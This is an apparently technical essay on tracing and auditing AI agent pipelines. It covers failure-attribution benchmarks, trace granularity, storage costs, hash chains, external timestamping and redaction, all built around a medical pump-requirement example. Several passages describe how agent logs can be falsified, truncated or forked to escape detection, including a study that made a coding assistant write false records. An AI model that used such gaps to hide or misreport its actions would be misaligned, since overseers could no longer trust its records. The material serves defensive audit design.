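Suppose that, in the pump case, the prompt template also contained an old example with a 90-second limit, and that either the template or revision 3 was enough to make the model write 90. Correcting only one of them would not change the output, because the other would still supply the number. An investigator who tested them one at a time would wrongly rule out both.

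Here, the step identified as the decisive error depends on which corrections the investigator allows. Correcting the search doesn't fix the run, so step 1 no longer counts. Replacing the draft in step 2 with a correct one does fix it, so step 2 becomes the decisive error, and the model gets the blame for copying a number that both its sources gave. An investigator could reject that correction as unfair, because a model with only those sources had no way to know the right limit. The first two steps would then both be cleared, and the script in step 3 would be the next candidate.

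Testing every combination of suspects quickly becomes expensive. Five suspects have 31 possible combinations, and at 20 drafts each that means 620 drafts. It is cheaper to remove all the suspects at once. If the fault disappears, the investigator puts them back one at a time. In this example, the 90 seconds would return with revision 3 alone and again with the template alone, which shows that each is sufficient. (This can still miss causes that work only in combination.)

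The original pump run has the opposite difficulty, because correcting either of two errors would have prevented the fault. The search returned a bad result, and the script never compared the limit with the specification in force. Under the definition, the search is the cause because it came first. A manufacturer may care more about the script, because a better check would also catch wrong limits from other sources. The investigation report should list both.

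### How often automated methods find the step

An engineer can review the pump run's five steps by hand. An agent's run may have hundreds of steps, so researchers have tried to get models to review them.

The starting point was Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of models on research and web tasks. Software assembled a team for each question in 126 of the runs, and a fixed, hand-built team handled the other 58. All the teams used GPT-4o. Labels identify the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive error occurred.

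*Who&When Pro*, from 2026, is much larger and starts from successful runs instead. Jin and colleagues replayed each run exactly up to a chosen point and injected an error there. They report keeping a run only if the error turned success into failure, which gave them 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step.

*AgenTracer* (2025) produces training data from both failed and successful runs. For a failed run, a model given the right answer proposes a correction at each step in turn, and the system reruns the task until it finds the earliest correction that works. For a successful run, the system inserts a fault. The developers then trained a small model on more than 2,000 of these examples.

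ReCast, by Jin and colleagues, feeds the trace to an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and records the model's internal activity as it reads each step. A small trained network then ranks the steps by how likely each is to be the decisive error. The team trained this network for Who&When on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs. The open model only reads the trace, so a company could in principle use the method on runs by a hosted model.

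The table gives the share of runs in which each method's first choice was the labelled step, as reported by Jin and colleagues. The Who&When Pro figures cover 1,251 text-only runs.

| Method | Who&When, assembled teams | Who&When, hand-built team | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.4% | 5.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole trace at once | 27.4% | 18.4% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% | 63.6% |
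| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% | not tested |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | 91.4% |

*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 50.0% accuracy for steps and 72.3% for agents, using a tool that first narrows the trace to a few candidates. The best step-level accuracy so far on failures that nobody planted is therefore about 50%, and it is lower on the hand-built team's runs. The 91.4% figure applies only to planted errors. The samples are also small, and on the 58 hand-built runs, ReCast beats the next best method in its comparison by only about five runs.

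An accuracy of one half is too low for an investigation report but may be good enough for a shortlist. On 85 failed runs from another benchmark, TraceElephant, ReCast ranked the labelled step first 36% of the time and in its top five 78% of the time. An engineer could test those five steps first, using replay.

The labels may partly explain the low scores. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several defensible causes, and that earlier poor results came largely from benchmarks that accept only one. Jin and colleagues' training data gives this some support. They had three strong models label each failed run, and all the valid answers agreed in only 51% of the runs. But ambiguity can't fully explain the scores, because every run in Who&When Pro contains a deliberately inserted error, and GPT-5.6 Luna still missed it two times out of three when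 it read the whole trace at once.

Labels can also miss what ended a run. Wang, Wen and colleagues scanned the raw Who&When data and found that 45% of the hand-built team's failures ended when the provider's content filter caused a crash. The surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A label that names a responsible agent cannot record this. A regulated pipeline should log such crashes as separate steps, or an investigator may blame a model for text it never produced.

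*AgentRx* (2026) may suit regulated work better than a general-purpose judge. It derives rules from tool definitions, company policies and the trace, checks every step against them, and logs each violation with its evidence. A model picks the critical step only after these checks. Its developers built it around 170 failed runs in settings such as incident management and web tasks. A manufacturer already has many suitable rules in writing, such as "Use only the revision in force".

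### Diagnosis from telemetry

Sometimes the cause is a broken component rather than a bad decision. The evidence is then in the *telemetry*, the monitoring data that records which component ran, for how long, and with what inputs and result. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tested whether models can diagnose such faults. In five applications, they introduced ten types of fault, including slow tools, corrupted responses and a safety check that let through what it should have blocked. Including fault-free runs for comparison, they collected 275 traces.

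DeepSeek-v4-pro, the best of the five models tested, named the right type of fault in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for guessing. It found the right component in 31% of the runs where there was one to find, and got both right in 22%. Accuracy depended heavily on the type of fault. Every model listed the right fault among its top three guesses in at least 23 of 25 cases when a tool returned an explicit error, but none did so in more than 5 of 25 when a tool returned altered content.

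Altered content is the fault most like the pump case, where the search ran normally but returned the wrong text. Giving the models a fault-free run of the same task helped with some faults, such as slow tools and oversized responses, but made corrupted content harder to recognize. This kind of telemetry is useful for detecting that something broke, but to find a wrong number, an investigator needs to know the right one.

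The diagnosis can also vary from run to run. When Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-v4-pro a second time at temperature 0, its first choice was different in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy barely changed. A company that uses a model to diagnose faults should record that diagnosis as carefully as it records the drafts.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Much of this evidence comes from errors that researchers planted, and nobody has shown that these resemble natural errors. ReCast scored 33% and 45% on two sets of natural errors and 91% on the planted errors in Who&When Pro, which suggests that planted errors are easier to find. But for Who&When Pro, Jin and colleagues trained ReCast on other runs from the same benchmark, and the traces were short, averaging about six steps. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had no such training, worked step by step and did about 2.5 times as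 well as guessing on the planted errors and 2.0 and 3.3 times as well on the two natural sets. The length of the traces may therefore explain much of the gap.

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets five conditions for trusting a planted fault. The fault must correspond to a documented kind of failure, and no trivial rule must be able to find it by exploiting how the data was made. Faulty and clean runs must look statistically alike, the labels must not depend on any detection method, and people must confirm that the fault is real.

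Zhao and colleagues tried twice to create their own data, and neither attempt met all five conditions. In the first, they edited real runs so that a step appeared to rely on an outdated version of a file, much like the pump's search. The edit left a mark in the record that a simple rule could find every time. In the second, they changed values instead, which removed the mark, but they found only 16 places, in 6 of 660 runs, where they could plant an outdated value. They left Who&When Pro out of their benchmark for different reasons, because its published data doesn't show which steps depended on which, or which failures came from the same original run.

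None of these benchmarks covers regulated artifacts. Their runs come from web research, programming, customer service and similar work, and none of the twelve other benchmarks in CatchBench's overview is described as including hazard analyses, device requirements or quality procedures. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a method would diagnose a faulty pump requirement. A manufacturer could test this by putting superseded specifications into a test copy of its index, generating requirements from it, and checking how often the method traces the wrong limits back to the search. The pipeline would retrieve the old documents as it normally does, so nobody would have to edit the traces and leave the giveaway marks that spoiled the CatchBench data.

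## How detailed the record should be

An investigator can test only the possible causes that the trace records. If the pump pipeline had kept only the approved requirement, no diagnostic method could have found the passage from revision 3. But a log with an entry for every token would make the search result hard to find among thousands of other entries. The size of the smallest event that a trace records is its *granularity*.

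### From the finished document to the token

Wang and colleagues list levels of granularity that run from a whole run down to a single token. Five levels are enough for a document pipeline, counting the finished artifact as one of them. Each includes everything in the rows above it:

| Level | What the pump record would contain | A question it answers | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
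| Final artifact | The requirement, the test and the signatures | Is this the text that the manager signed? | Where did 90 seconds come from? |
| Run | The request, the run manifest and the outcome | Which model and pipeline version produced the draft? | What did the search return? |
| Step | The name, time and status of all five steps | Did the check run before the review? | Which revision did the model receive? |
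| Field | The query, the ranked passages, the full prompt and response, and the values the script compared | Did revision 3 reach the model, and where did revision 4 rank? | Would the limit have changed without the passage? |
| Token | The probability of "90" and of its alternatives | How close was the model to writing another number? | Why did the model favor 90? |

An auditor would need field-level records to answer most questions about the pump. The survey also describes a claim level, which links each statement in a text to its evidence, but a person or a model usually has to add those links after the run.

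A detailed record can still leave out important information. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes an *interaction log*, which contains the prompts and responses, from a *runtime trace*, which contains tool calls with their arguments and results. An interaction log of the pump run would include the passage from revision 3, because the pipeline had copied it into the prompt, but not the search query or the passage from revision 4 that ranked just below the cutoff.

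### Trace density

*Trace density* is a natural name for how much of a run the trace captures, but the term has no settled definition. It combines two properties that a company should measure separately. *Coverage* is the share of the run's decisions that left any record. *Detail* is how fully the trace describes each recorded decision.

Suppose one pipeline stores the complete prompt and response for the pump's drafting step and nothing about the other four steps, so its record is very detailed but covers only one decision in five. Another pipeline logs the name, time and status of all five steps, which gives full coverage but very little detail. The two records might get the same density score, and neither would show that revision 4 ranked sixth.

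Coverage is hard to calculate because nobody has a definitive list of a run's decisions. Finding out whether a choice affected the artifact or a later step can require replaying the run with a different choice. In practice, the company has to write its own list of decisions in advance and measure its records against it.

Wang and colleagues say that measures of trace completeness and of the share of dependencies recorded are not yet available. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has the closest published measures. It presents QuantHarness, a system in which models turn written requests into trading strategies. One measure is the share of required evidence that an auditor can find in a run's record. Another is the share of a task's requirements that the run's records show being met. In one example, a strategy had to hold cash whenever no stock passed its filters. The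 code did this correctly, but the records didn't identify a day on which it happened, so only three of the four trading requirements (75%) had evidence from the run. Similarly, if a pump pipeline has a rule that rejects superseded passages, a log with no rejections doesn't show that the rule works.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, compare logging tools by the kinds of information they capture. Their ten criteria include whether a tool captures inputs and results, permissions, and messages between components. A tool could meet all ten and still miss half the decisions in a particular run. After reviewing 90 studies, they conclude that detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

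### The case for stopping at the step

Wang and colleagues recommend something close to the opposite of recording everything at the finest level of detail a company can afford. Their argument depends on how people can establish each type of link between items in a trace.

An ordinary log of calls already shows what each step used and generated. Splitting it into smaller events adds entries but no new type of link. It still takes a replay to show that a draft depended on a source passage, and someone's judgment to show that the passage supports the draft.

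They would therefore keep the log at step level and spend the rest of the budget on replay hooks and an annotation protocol. *Replay hooks* are places in the program where an investigator can restore the run's state, change one item and continue. An *annotation protocol* sets written rules for judging support, including how strong the evidence must be, and includes a report of how often the judges agree. For the pump, a token log would add separate entries for "within", "90" and "seconds", but an investigator would learn far more about the cause by having the model draft the requirement 20 times with the passage and 20 times without it.

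The argument for step-level records makes most sense as a case for one entry per step, with that step's complete inputs and outputs. A bare list of steps wouldn't be enough, because it would omit the revision number, and according to the same survey, agents with tools need records of individual parameters. The argument rests on definitions, so it doesn't show how much this level of detail helps in practice.

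Each entry in an audit trail can cover too much or too little. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a long review of how to operate AI systems that write software, describes both problems. If a single entry covers a plan, three tool calls, an edit and a test, an investigator can't tell which of them introduced the fault. If every token or fragment of output gets its own entry, the trace has thousands of events and the investigator can't see the decisions among them.

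Jarmak would divide the work into the smallest pieces that each have one actor, a known input and a result that another component relies on, and give each piece one entry. The pump's search would get an entry because the drafting step uses its result, but the token "90" would not, because nothing else in the pipeline uses it until the draft is complete. If the model instead filled in the time limit as a separate field, and a script checked that field before the pipeline assembled the sentence, the limit would get its own entry.

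### When finer detail helps

Token probabilities can show an engineer that the model only narrowly favored "90" over "30", which no step-level record contains. But they don't show where the preference came from. A probability of 0.52 for "90" could reflect the retrieved passage, the model's training or both.

However, a replay can take much less computation if the investigator uses token probabilities. The investigator can give the model the original prompt and the draft up to the word "within", record the probability that the next token is "90", then remove the passage and repeat the calculation. If the probability falls from 0.96 to 0.08 (invented figures), these two model calls provide much the same evidence as forty drafts, at least for that wording of the sentence. This works poorly if the model reasons in writing first. Once "90 seconds" appears in its reasoning, the probability of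 "90" in the draft will be close to 1 with or without the passage, so the investigator would have to remove the reasoning too.

The replay provides the comparison, so the company doesn't strictly need the probabilities from the original run. They are still worth storing because nobody can recalculate them once the provider withdraws the model.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) proposes four levels of traceability, L0 to L3. At L1, an auditor can recover a run's steps and their order, which most monitoring software already allows, according to the paper. At L2, an investigator can change one step and rerun it while the rest of the run keeps its original random draws. L3 requires a record that supports a causal claim against a hostile reader and includes the claim's uncertainty.

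To reach L2 on its own server, a manufacturer needs to record the seed, the GPU model, the batch invariance setting and the other conditions that make reruns identical. An unchanged replay then reproduces the original draft exactly. If the limit changes when the investigator removes the passage, the change can't be due to chance, so one pair of runs is enough to show that the passage affected the limit in that draft. Finding out whether the passage usually has this effect still takes repeated runs with different seeds. The settings take up only a few hundred bytes in the run manifest, and few other details are as useful for their size.

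The argument for step-level logging holds in both examples. The settings apply to the whole run, and they make a replay hook reliable. The probabilities matter for only a few tokens in a document, which is a reason to store only those. An auditor who only wants to check an approval needs no token records, just the run artifact that Mandl and colleagues propose.

### What fuller traces add to a diagnosis

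Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tested how much the diagnosis of failed runs improves when the trace includes each step's input. They built TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs from three agent systems that did research, web and programming tasks. A small program between each system and its language model copied every request and passed it on, so they could record complete inputs without changing the agents. A manufacturer could collect prompts the same way.

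Three experienced developers labelled the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The researchers then had GPT-4o, now an old model, look for both. It could view an overview of the run and open individual steps. They repeated the test with parts of the record removed:

| What the model could read | Found the component | Found the step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
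| Everything except the system's configuration and design | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except the steps' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports a 76% relative improvement in finding the step, from 17% to 30%, or 13 percentage points. That is still a large gain from information the software already had at the time. Removing the inputs alone lowered the rate by 11 points and removing the configuration alone lowered it by 7, but removing both lowered it by only 13, so the two probably overlap. A company that can keep only one of them should keep the inputs, which is where revision 3 appears in the pump run.

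The researchers also reviewed the 184 failures in Who&When, an older benchmark whose traces contain only outputs. They concluded that a developer couldn't reliably find the cause of at least 21% of them. Some of the low scores in automated diagnosis may therefore come from poor records as well as weak methods.

Early errors were hard to find even with complete traces. In runs of Magentic-One, the system with a fixed team of agents, the model found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third but only 8% of those in the first third. The pump's fault is an early error, because the search went wrong before the model wrote anything.

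Adding replay raised accuracy for steps from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220, a smaller gain than the case for replay hooks might lead one to expect. But this was a weaker test than drafting a requirement twenty times under each condition, because the method changed the input at up to three suspected steps and watched only the next three steps each time. The results suggest that a company should record complete inputs before spending money on replay.

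### The same files with and without an index

More detail also makes a record harder to read. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-4o the full traces one step at a time, it found the decisive step in 17% of runs, compared with 28% when they showed it the whole trace at once. They suspect the growing text exceeded what the model could handle.

Mao and colleagues tested whether organizing a record helps. Their system keeps the output of every stage, including versions that failed a check. They took 44 records from 30 tasks. In 28, they had altered the strategy's code after a reviewing model approved it. The system accepted the altered code in 14 of those 28 because they had switched off the check that would have caught it.

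GPT-5.5 acted as the auditor. For each record it had to find 12 or 13 pieces of evidence, such as the validation report and the approved code, and return the exact location and hash of each. The researchers then tried to replay the run from the files GPT-5.5 had found. They repeated the validation and the test on historical market data, and reconstructed the system's decision to accept or reject the strategy. They took the reviewing model's recommendation from the record instead of calling that model again.

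| What the auditor received | Evidence found | Runs replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files organized by stage, with descriptive names, links and an index | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files with numbers for names, and no links or index | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Only the final strategy and summaries | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The middle row makes the unorganized files look worse than they were. They contained everything a replay needed, but a replay couldn't start if a single file was missing from the auditor's answer. The auditor had to find 21 or 22 items, including the replay inputs, in at most 12 lookups, and only the organized version let it fetch several items in one lookup. The experiment therefore measures the combined value of an index and a faster search tool to an auditor with little time. An engineer with a few hours might well have replayed some of the unorganized runs.

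More time with the final files alone wouldn't have helped, because most of the evidence wasn't in them. An auditor who receives only the pump requirement, its test and two signatures also lacks most of the evidence.

A company can keep a record that is both complete and readable. The LEDGER system from Kim and colleagues sorts the raw transcript of a session into a few types of record, such as messages, tool calls and results, and links each one to the original. A graph built on these records connects claims to evidence, so a reviewer can start from a claim and open the raw text only where it matters.

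### What the storage costs

Keeping the full prompt for every step sounds expensive, and in a long run it is certainly wasteful. An agent usually sends the model everything that has happened so far, so each prompt repeats the one before it and adds a little. Suppose a run has 200 steps, each step adds 1,000 tokens, and a token takes 4 bytes. Storing every prompt in full takes

$$4 \times 1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 200) = 4{,}000 \times \frac{200 \times 201}{2} \approx 80\ \text{MB}$$

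Storing each passage once takes

$$4 \times 1{,}000 \times 200 = 0.8\ \text{MB}$$

Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the larger figure and only doubles the smaller one.

The company still has to be able to rebuild each prompt. For large inputs, Jarmak suggests *content-addressed* references, which identify each passage by its hash. Each prompt then becomes a list of hashes. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so the 20,100 references in the 200 prompts add about 0.6 MB. The pipeline should also store a hash of each complete prompt as sent, so that an engineer can confirm that the rebuilt text is identical. A reference such as "alarm specification, current revision" would be useless, because it will lead to a different text once revision 5 appears.

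For a manufacturer with 2,000 such runs, the full prompts would fill about 160 GB and the shared passages with their references about 3 GB. Both fit on an ordinary drive. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates the storage needed for short audit entries. A run with a thousand 512-byte entries takes about half a megabyte. A million such runs a day would take about half a terabyte, though few companies draft that many hazard analyses. According to the same paper, simple logging adds little overhead, and most of the delay comes from scanning content and from checks that use a model.

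Unlike most other records, token-level records can take up a lot of storage. If a model can choose among 100,000 tokens and each probability takes 2 bytes, the full set of probabilities for one position takes 200 kB. A run that generates 200,000 tokens would need 40 GB. Keeping only the 20 most likely candidates for each position, at 8 bytes each, reduces that to 32 MB. Keeping those candidates only for the numbers in the final requirement takes a few kilobytes at most.

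Disk space is therefore rarely a good reason for a manufacturer to leave out a prompt. The time people spend judging whether passages support claims is a more serious concern, and a fuller record also exposes more private data. Jarmak points out that a pipeline runs more slowly if it waits for each entry to reach the disk, but if it writes entries in the background, it may lose the last few in a crash, which are often the ones an investigator wants. Jarmak advises deciding for each type of event how securely the pipeline must store it, and leaving lost events visible as gaps.

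### Choosing the detail for each decision

The right amount of detail depends on how much harm a wrong choice could do and on whether the company could repeat or undo it. Jarmak applies a similar rule to saving results during a run. A program can simply repeat a cheap calculation that always gives the same answer, but it should save a result that was slow or expensive to get, that affects the outside world, or that nobody could reproduce from the recorded inputs. This is an engineer's judgment, and no controlled experiment has tested it. For the pump pipeline, it might lead to these choices:

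| Decision | Harm if wrong | Can the company repeat or undo it? | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the specification into passages | Moderate | Yes, the same code gives the same passages | The code version and a hash of the result |
| Suggesting a title for the draft | Slight | Yes, anyone can change the title | The ordinary entry for the step |
| Selecting passages about the alarm | Serious | Only while the index stays the same | The query, the passages, those just below the cutoff and the index snapshot |
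| Writing the alarm limit | Serious | Not reliably with a hosted model | The exact prompt and response, the settings and, if available, the probabilities for the number |
| Sending the approved test to an outside laboratory | Serious | No | The exact text, the approver, an entry before the action and another after it |

The last row needs two entries because the pipeline could crash between sending the test and recording that it did so. If there is an entry for the intended action but none for its result, an engineer should call the laboratory before sending anything again. In Jarmak's system, a missing result stops the run until a person has checked what happened.

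The harm column is the hardest to fill in, because an important decision can look routine at the time. Nobody reviewing the pump run saw anything unusual in the search. When the harm is uncertain, the company should keep whatever it couldn't regenerate, because it can delete detail later but can't add any. It can then adjust what it records whenever an investigation stalls. Jarmak treats the first question that an investigator can't answer from a trace as a defect in the logging, and adds the smallest event or link needed to answer it.

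## Protecting the record and the private data in it

An auditor can't rely on a record, however detailed, if someone could have changed it since the run. An employee who wanted to hide the pump's fault could open the trace and replace "revision 3" with "revision 4". A hash chain would expose this change with only one hash kept somewhere safe, instead of a separate hash for each of the thousands of entries a pipeline may write in a day.

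### How a hash chain exposes an edit

In a *hash chain*, the hash of each entry depends on the hash of the entry before it. If $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, the hash of entry $i$ is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\ \text{record}_i)$$

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. Suppose the pump pipeline writes three records and someone later changes the second one (the hashes are invented and shortened):

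| Entry | Original record | Stored hash | Record after the edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search returned revision 3 | a41c | Unchanged | a41c |
| 2 | Draft gives 90 seconds | 7f09 | Draft gives 30 seconds | 19d5 |
| 3 | Engineer E-22 accepted the draft | c2e8 | Unchanged | 60bb |

An auditor recomputes the hashes in order, starting with the first record. The second hash no longer matches because that record's text has changed. The third doesn't match either, although nobody changed that record, because its calculation includes the second hash.

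However, the hash function is public, so anyone who can write to the file can recalculate the hashes, replace 7f09 with 19d5 and c2e8 with 60bb, and make the chain consistent again. Only someone who had kept a copy of c2e8 could detect the change. Deleting the last entry is even easier, because the first two form a valid chain on their own.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a hash chain by tampering with a synthetic log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. Each entry stored only the hash of the one before it. The chain exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, because no later entry stored its hash. It also missed every *fork*, in which someone shows different readers different continuations of the same log. The researchers detected the forks only by comparing them with hashes stored outside the system.

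### Who should hold the latest hash

The latest hash depends on every earlier entry, so protecting that one value protects the whole chain. A company can sign the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An employee without the private key then can't pass off a rebuilt chain as the original, but the company still can because it holds the key. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, readers still have to trust the operator if the log stays under the operator's control.

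The company should therefore send the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals. One way is to get a *trusted timestamp*, whose format is set by the internet standard RFC 3161. The company sends the hash to a timestamping authority, which signs it together with the time. If the authority stamped the pump log's hash on the day of the run, the manufacturer can't have written those entries five months later, when the complaint arrived.

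Another option is a transparency log, a public list of hashes that its operator can only add to. A dishonest operator could show different lists to different people. NovaFabric, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder, uses an existing defense in which several independent witnesses sign each version of the list before anyone accepts it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, which lets two companies in a dispute check a record without having agreed beforehand on whom to trust. They estimate the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events if the system posts a hash after every 100 events. They concede that a timestamping authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when both sides already accept the same auditor. A manufacturer with a regular auditor could probably email the hash to that auditor every day. With any of these methods, someone could still change entries written since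 the last hash was posted or sent without being detected.

Write-once storage prevents a file from being changed or deleted until a set date. Amazon Web Services recommends its own version for compliance records in *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*. Write-once storage complements a hash chain, which can show that a record is missing but can't restore it. If the only copy of a log's contents is lost, a hash stored elsewhere proves little more than that the log once existed.

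### What an intact chain leaves open

All these methods protect a record only after the pipeline has written it, so a record that was false or incomplete from the start will pass their checks. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with aider, a coding assistant. The researchers added a hash chain to aider's log and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the log left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it contained a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

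Logs can also lose events without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, the program rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the records were missing tool calls that the model had made.

Careful reading misses much tampering, so it is a poor substitute for better records. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

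Few agent systems offer even the limited protection of a hash chain. The descriptions that Wang and colleagues reviewed lack both tamper-evidence and *attestation*, which roughly means that another party can vouch for the trace. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches it surveyed.

Published descriptions can leave features out, so the source code is better evidence. Dai and colleagues had a model read the code of sixteen agent frameworks. It found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen had nothing similar, and the other three had an append-only log that the framework wrote itself. A second model agreed with 15 of the 16 verdicts.

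### Finding events that nobody logged

To find a missing event, someone has to compare the log with a record that a different party wrote. The pipeline, the gateway that forwards requests and the provider can each record a model call. Suppose the pump pipeline's log shows one drafting call, while the gateway's log and the provider's bill both show three. The auditor has good reason to ask whether the engineer generated three drafts and kept only one. The comparison is much easier if all the records use the same identifier for each call.

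*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification. It lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account, so the fourth email doesn't prove misconduct. Zhao and colleagues would call that email undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

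They also prove, under a simple model of who controls which records, that a company's own log can never be enough to support such a claim. The pump pipeline could make one drafting call and log it, or make three and log only that one. Both histories leave the same log, so any check that uses only the log must give the same result for both, even though "Every call is in the log" is true only of the first. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature covers only what the log contains.

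Refuting a claim takes much less evidence. In the same case, the agent's interface logged that a user confirmed another email, but the separate server that issues approvals had no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, that one email refutes the firm's claim. If the server had lost its log for that hour, the missing approval would prove nothing, and the auditor should report the lost log as a separate problem. For the pump, the approval should therefore come from a signing system outside the pipeline, because a pipeline that records its own approvals can't confirm them.

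Dai and colleagues tested such a comparison on coding agents. One program recorded everything that passed between the agent software and the model, and another recorded every process the agent started and every file it changed. An event that appeared only in this outside record had been left out of the agent's log, and one that appeared only in the agent's log had been made up or altered. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate changes and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

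That result depended on well-tuned rules. Agent software legitimately adds some text to a log, so the rules need exemptions. In another test, the rules still flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, even with the exemptions the researchers had specified beforehand. A manufacturer will probably need some time to adapt the rules to its own log format.

If the company controls the outside record, others still have to trust the company. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their own record exactly. This comparison wouldn't catch a program that showed the model a false test result, because the false result would appear in every copy of the conversation. In 11 runs of this kind, the record of processes revealed the false result by showing that the test had ended with an error.

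If each outside system issues a signed receipt for every action, an auditor can verify the receipts but can't tell whether any are missing. *Notarized Agents* (2026) suggests sending each receipt to several independent logs, so that hiding a receipt would require every log's operator to cooperate.

### A trail that starts before the run

The pump's fault began before any model call, when someone left revision 3 in the search index. Comparing call records would not reveal this. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that covers a system's whole life, from training and choosing a model, through adapting, testing and deploying it, to monitoring and incidents. The trail records *lifecycle events*, each with the people responsible and, for decisions, their reasons. The proposal treats a retrieval index as a versioned asset, so the trail should show who updated the pump index when revision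 4 came into force, and that revision 3 remained in it.

The design has three layers:

1. **Capture.** *Emitters*, small pieces of code attached to existing software, write an event whenever something relevant happens, such as a change to a prompt template. People add approvals, waivers of standard controls and formal statements, for instance that testing is complete.
2. **Store.** An append-only store adds each event to a hash chain. Organizations that want stronger protection can add signatures or lodge hashes outside.
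3. **Use.** An auditor interface verifies the chain, filters events by model or deployment, compares versions and exports evidence. The trail can also record who exported what.

Companies can use the design without sharing their logs. A model provider could publish a signed reference to an entry in its trail, with the hash of a test report. The manufacturer could then include that reference in its own trail without seeing the report.

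Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library to show that this is feasible. It connects to a common library for training models and to a framework for web services, and a command-line tool records human decisions. All events go into one text file, whose first entry uses the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. A checking function recomputes the hashes in the chain and reports the first mismatch.

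They tried the library only on example components, which produced a short sample log. The paper describes the overhead as modest but gives no measurements, and its two incidents, at a bank and a health system, are invented. It also states that recomputing the chain can confirm that nobody has cut the log short, but as the three-record example shows, the auditor would need a later hash that someone else had kept.

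### Full text, redacted text, encrypted text or hashes

For web requests, the library stores hashes and, optionally, a short preview of the text. The reason is privacy. A prompt for a hazard analysis may contain an unpublished design, and the complaint reports behind it may name patients. A company can store a prompt in four main ways:

| What the company keeps | What an auditor can do with it | Main drawback |
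|---|---|---|
| Full text | Read it, search it and replay the run | One leak exposes everything |
| Redacted text | Read most of it | The filter may remove something the auditor needs |
| Encrypted text | Everything that full text allows, given the key | Losing the key destroys the evidence |
| Hash only | Confirm that a copy from elsewhere is identical | Nothing to read, search or replay |

AWS advises redacting personal data before it reaches storage, because otherwise every later use of the log would raise data protection concerns. This is sensible for patients' names, but a filter could mistake a batch number for a phone number and permanently remove it. Wang and colleagues warn that hiding parts of a trace can remove the very information a verifier needs. A redacted prompt also no longer matches the hash of the original, so the pipeline should store the filter's settings and a hash of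 each version.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a hazard analysis tool that stores only hashes unless the user asks for more. The tool uses language models to draft a Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe interactions between the parts of a system. The researchers also applied STPA to the tool itself, which they call Meta-STPA, and derived eight rules for it, including that default and a requirement to log every model call.

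Every run of the tool writes a manifest with the versions of the tool, its code and Python, along with the model, temperature, seed and full command. The manifest also contains hashes of the system description and the "constitution", the list of principles that the tool adds to its prompts. A second file gets one line per model call, with the time, step, settings, token counts and hashes of the prompt and response. This file includes the full text of prompts and responses only if the user turns that option on.

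Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that the same seed and temperature may not produce the same output, so they rely on the hashes to prove what the tool sent and received. But only someone who has the texts can use the hashes to verify this.

A hash can confirm that a saved copy of a prompt matches the original, but its 32 bytes can't contain a ten-page text. If nobody kept a copy, the only way to recover the prompt is to guess it and compare each guess's hash with the recorded one. An engineer might manage this by rebuilding the prompt from its template and source documents, but a single extra space would produce a different hash, which wouldn't show how close the guess was.

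Short, predictable text is easy to recover from its hash by guessing. A century contains about 36,500 dates, and an ordinary laptop can hash all of them in well under a second, so a plain hash of a patient's date of birth hides almost nothing. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents such guessing, provided the company keeps the value secret.

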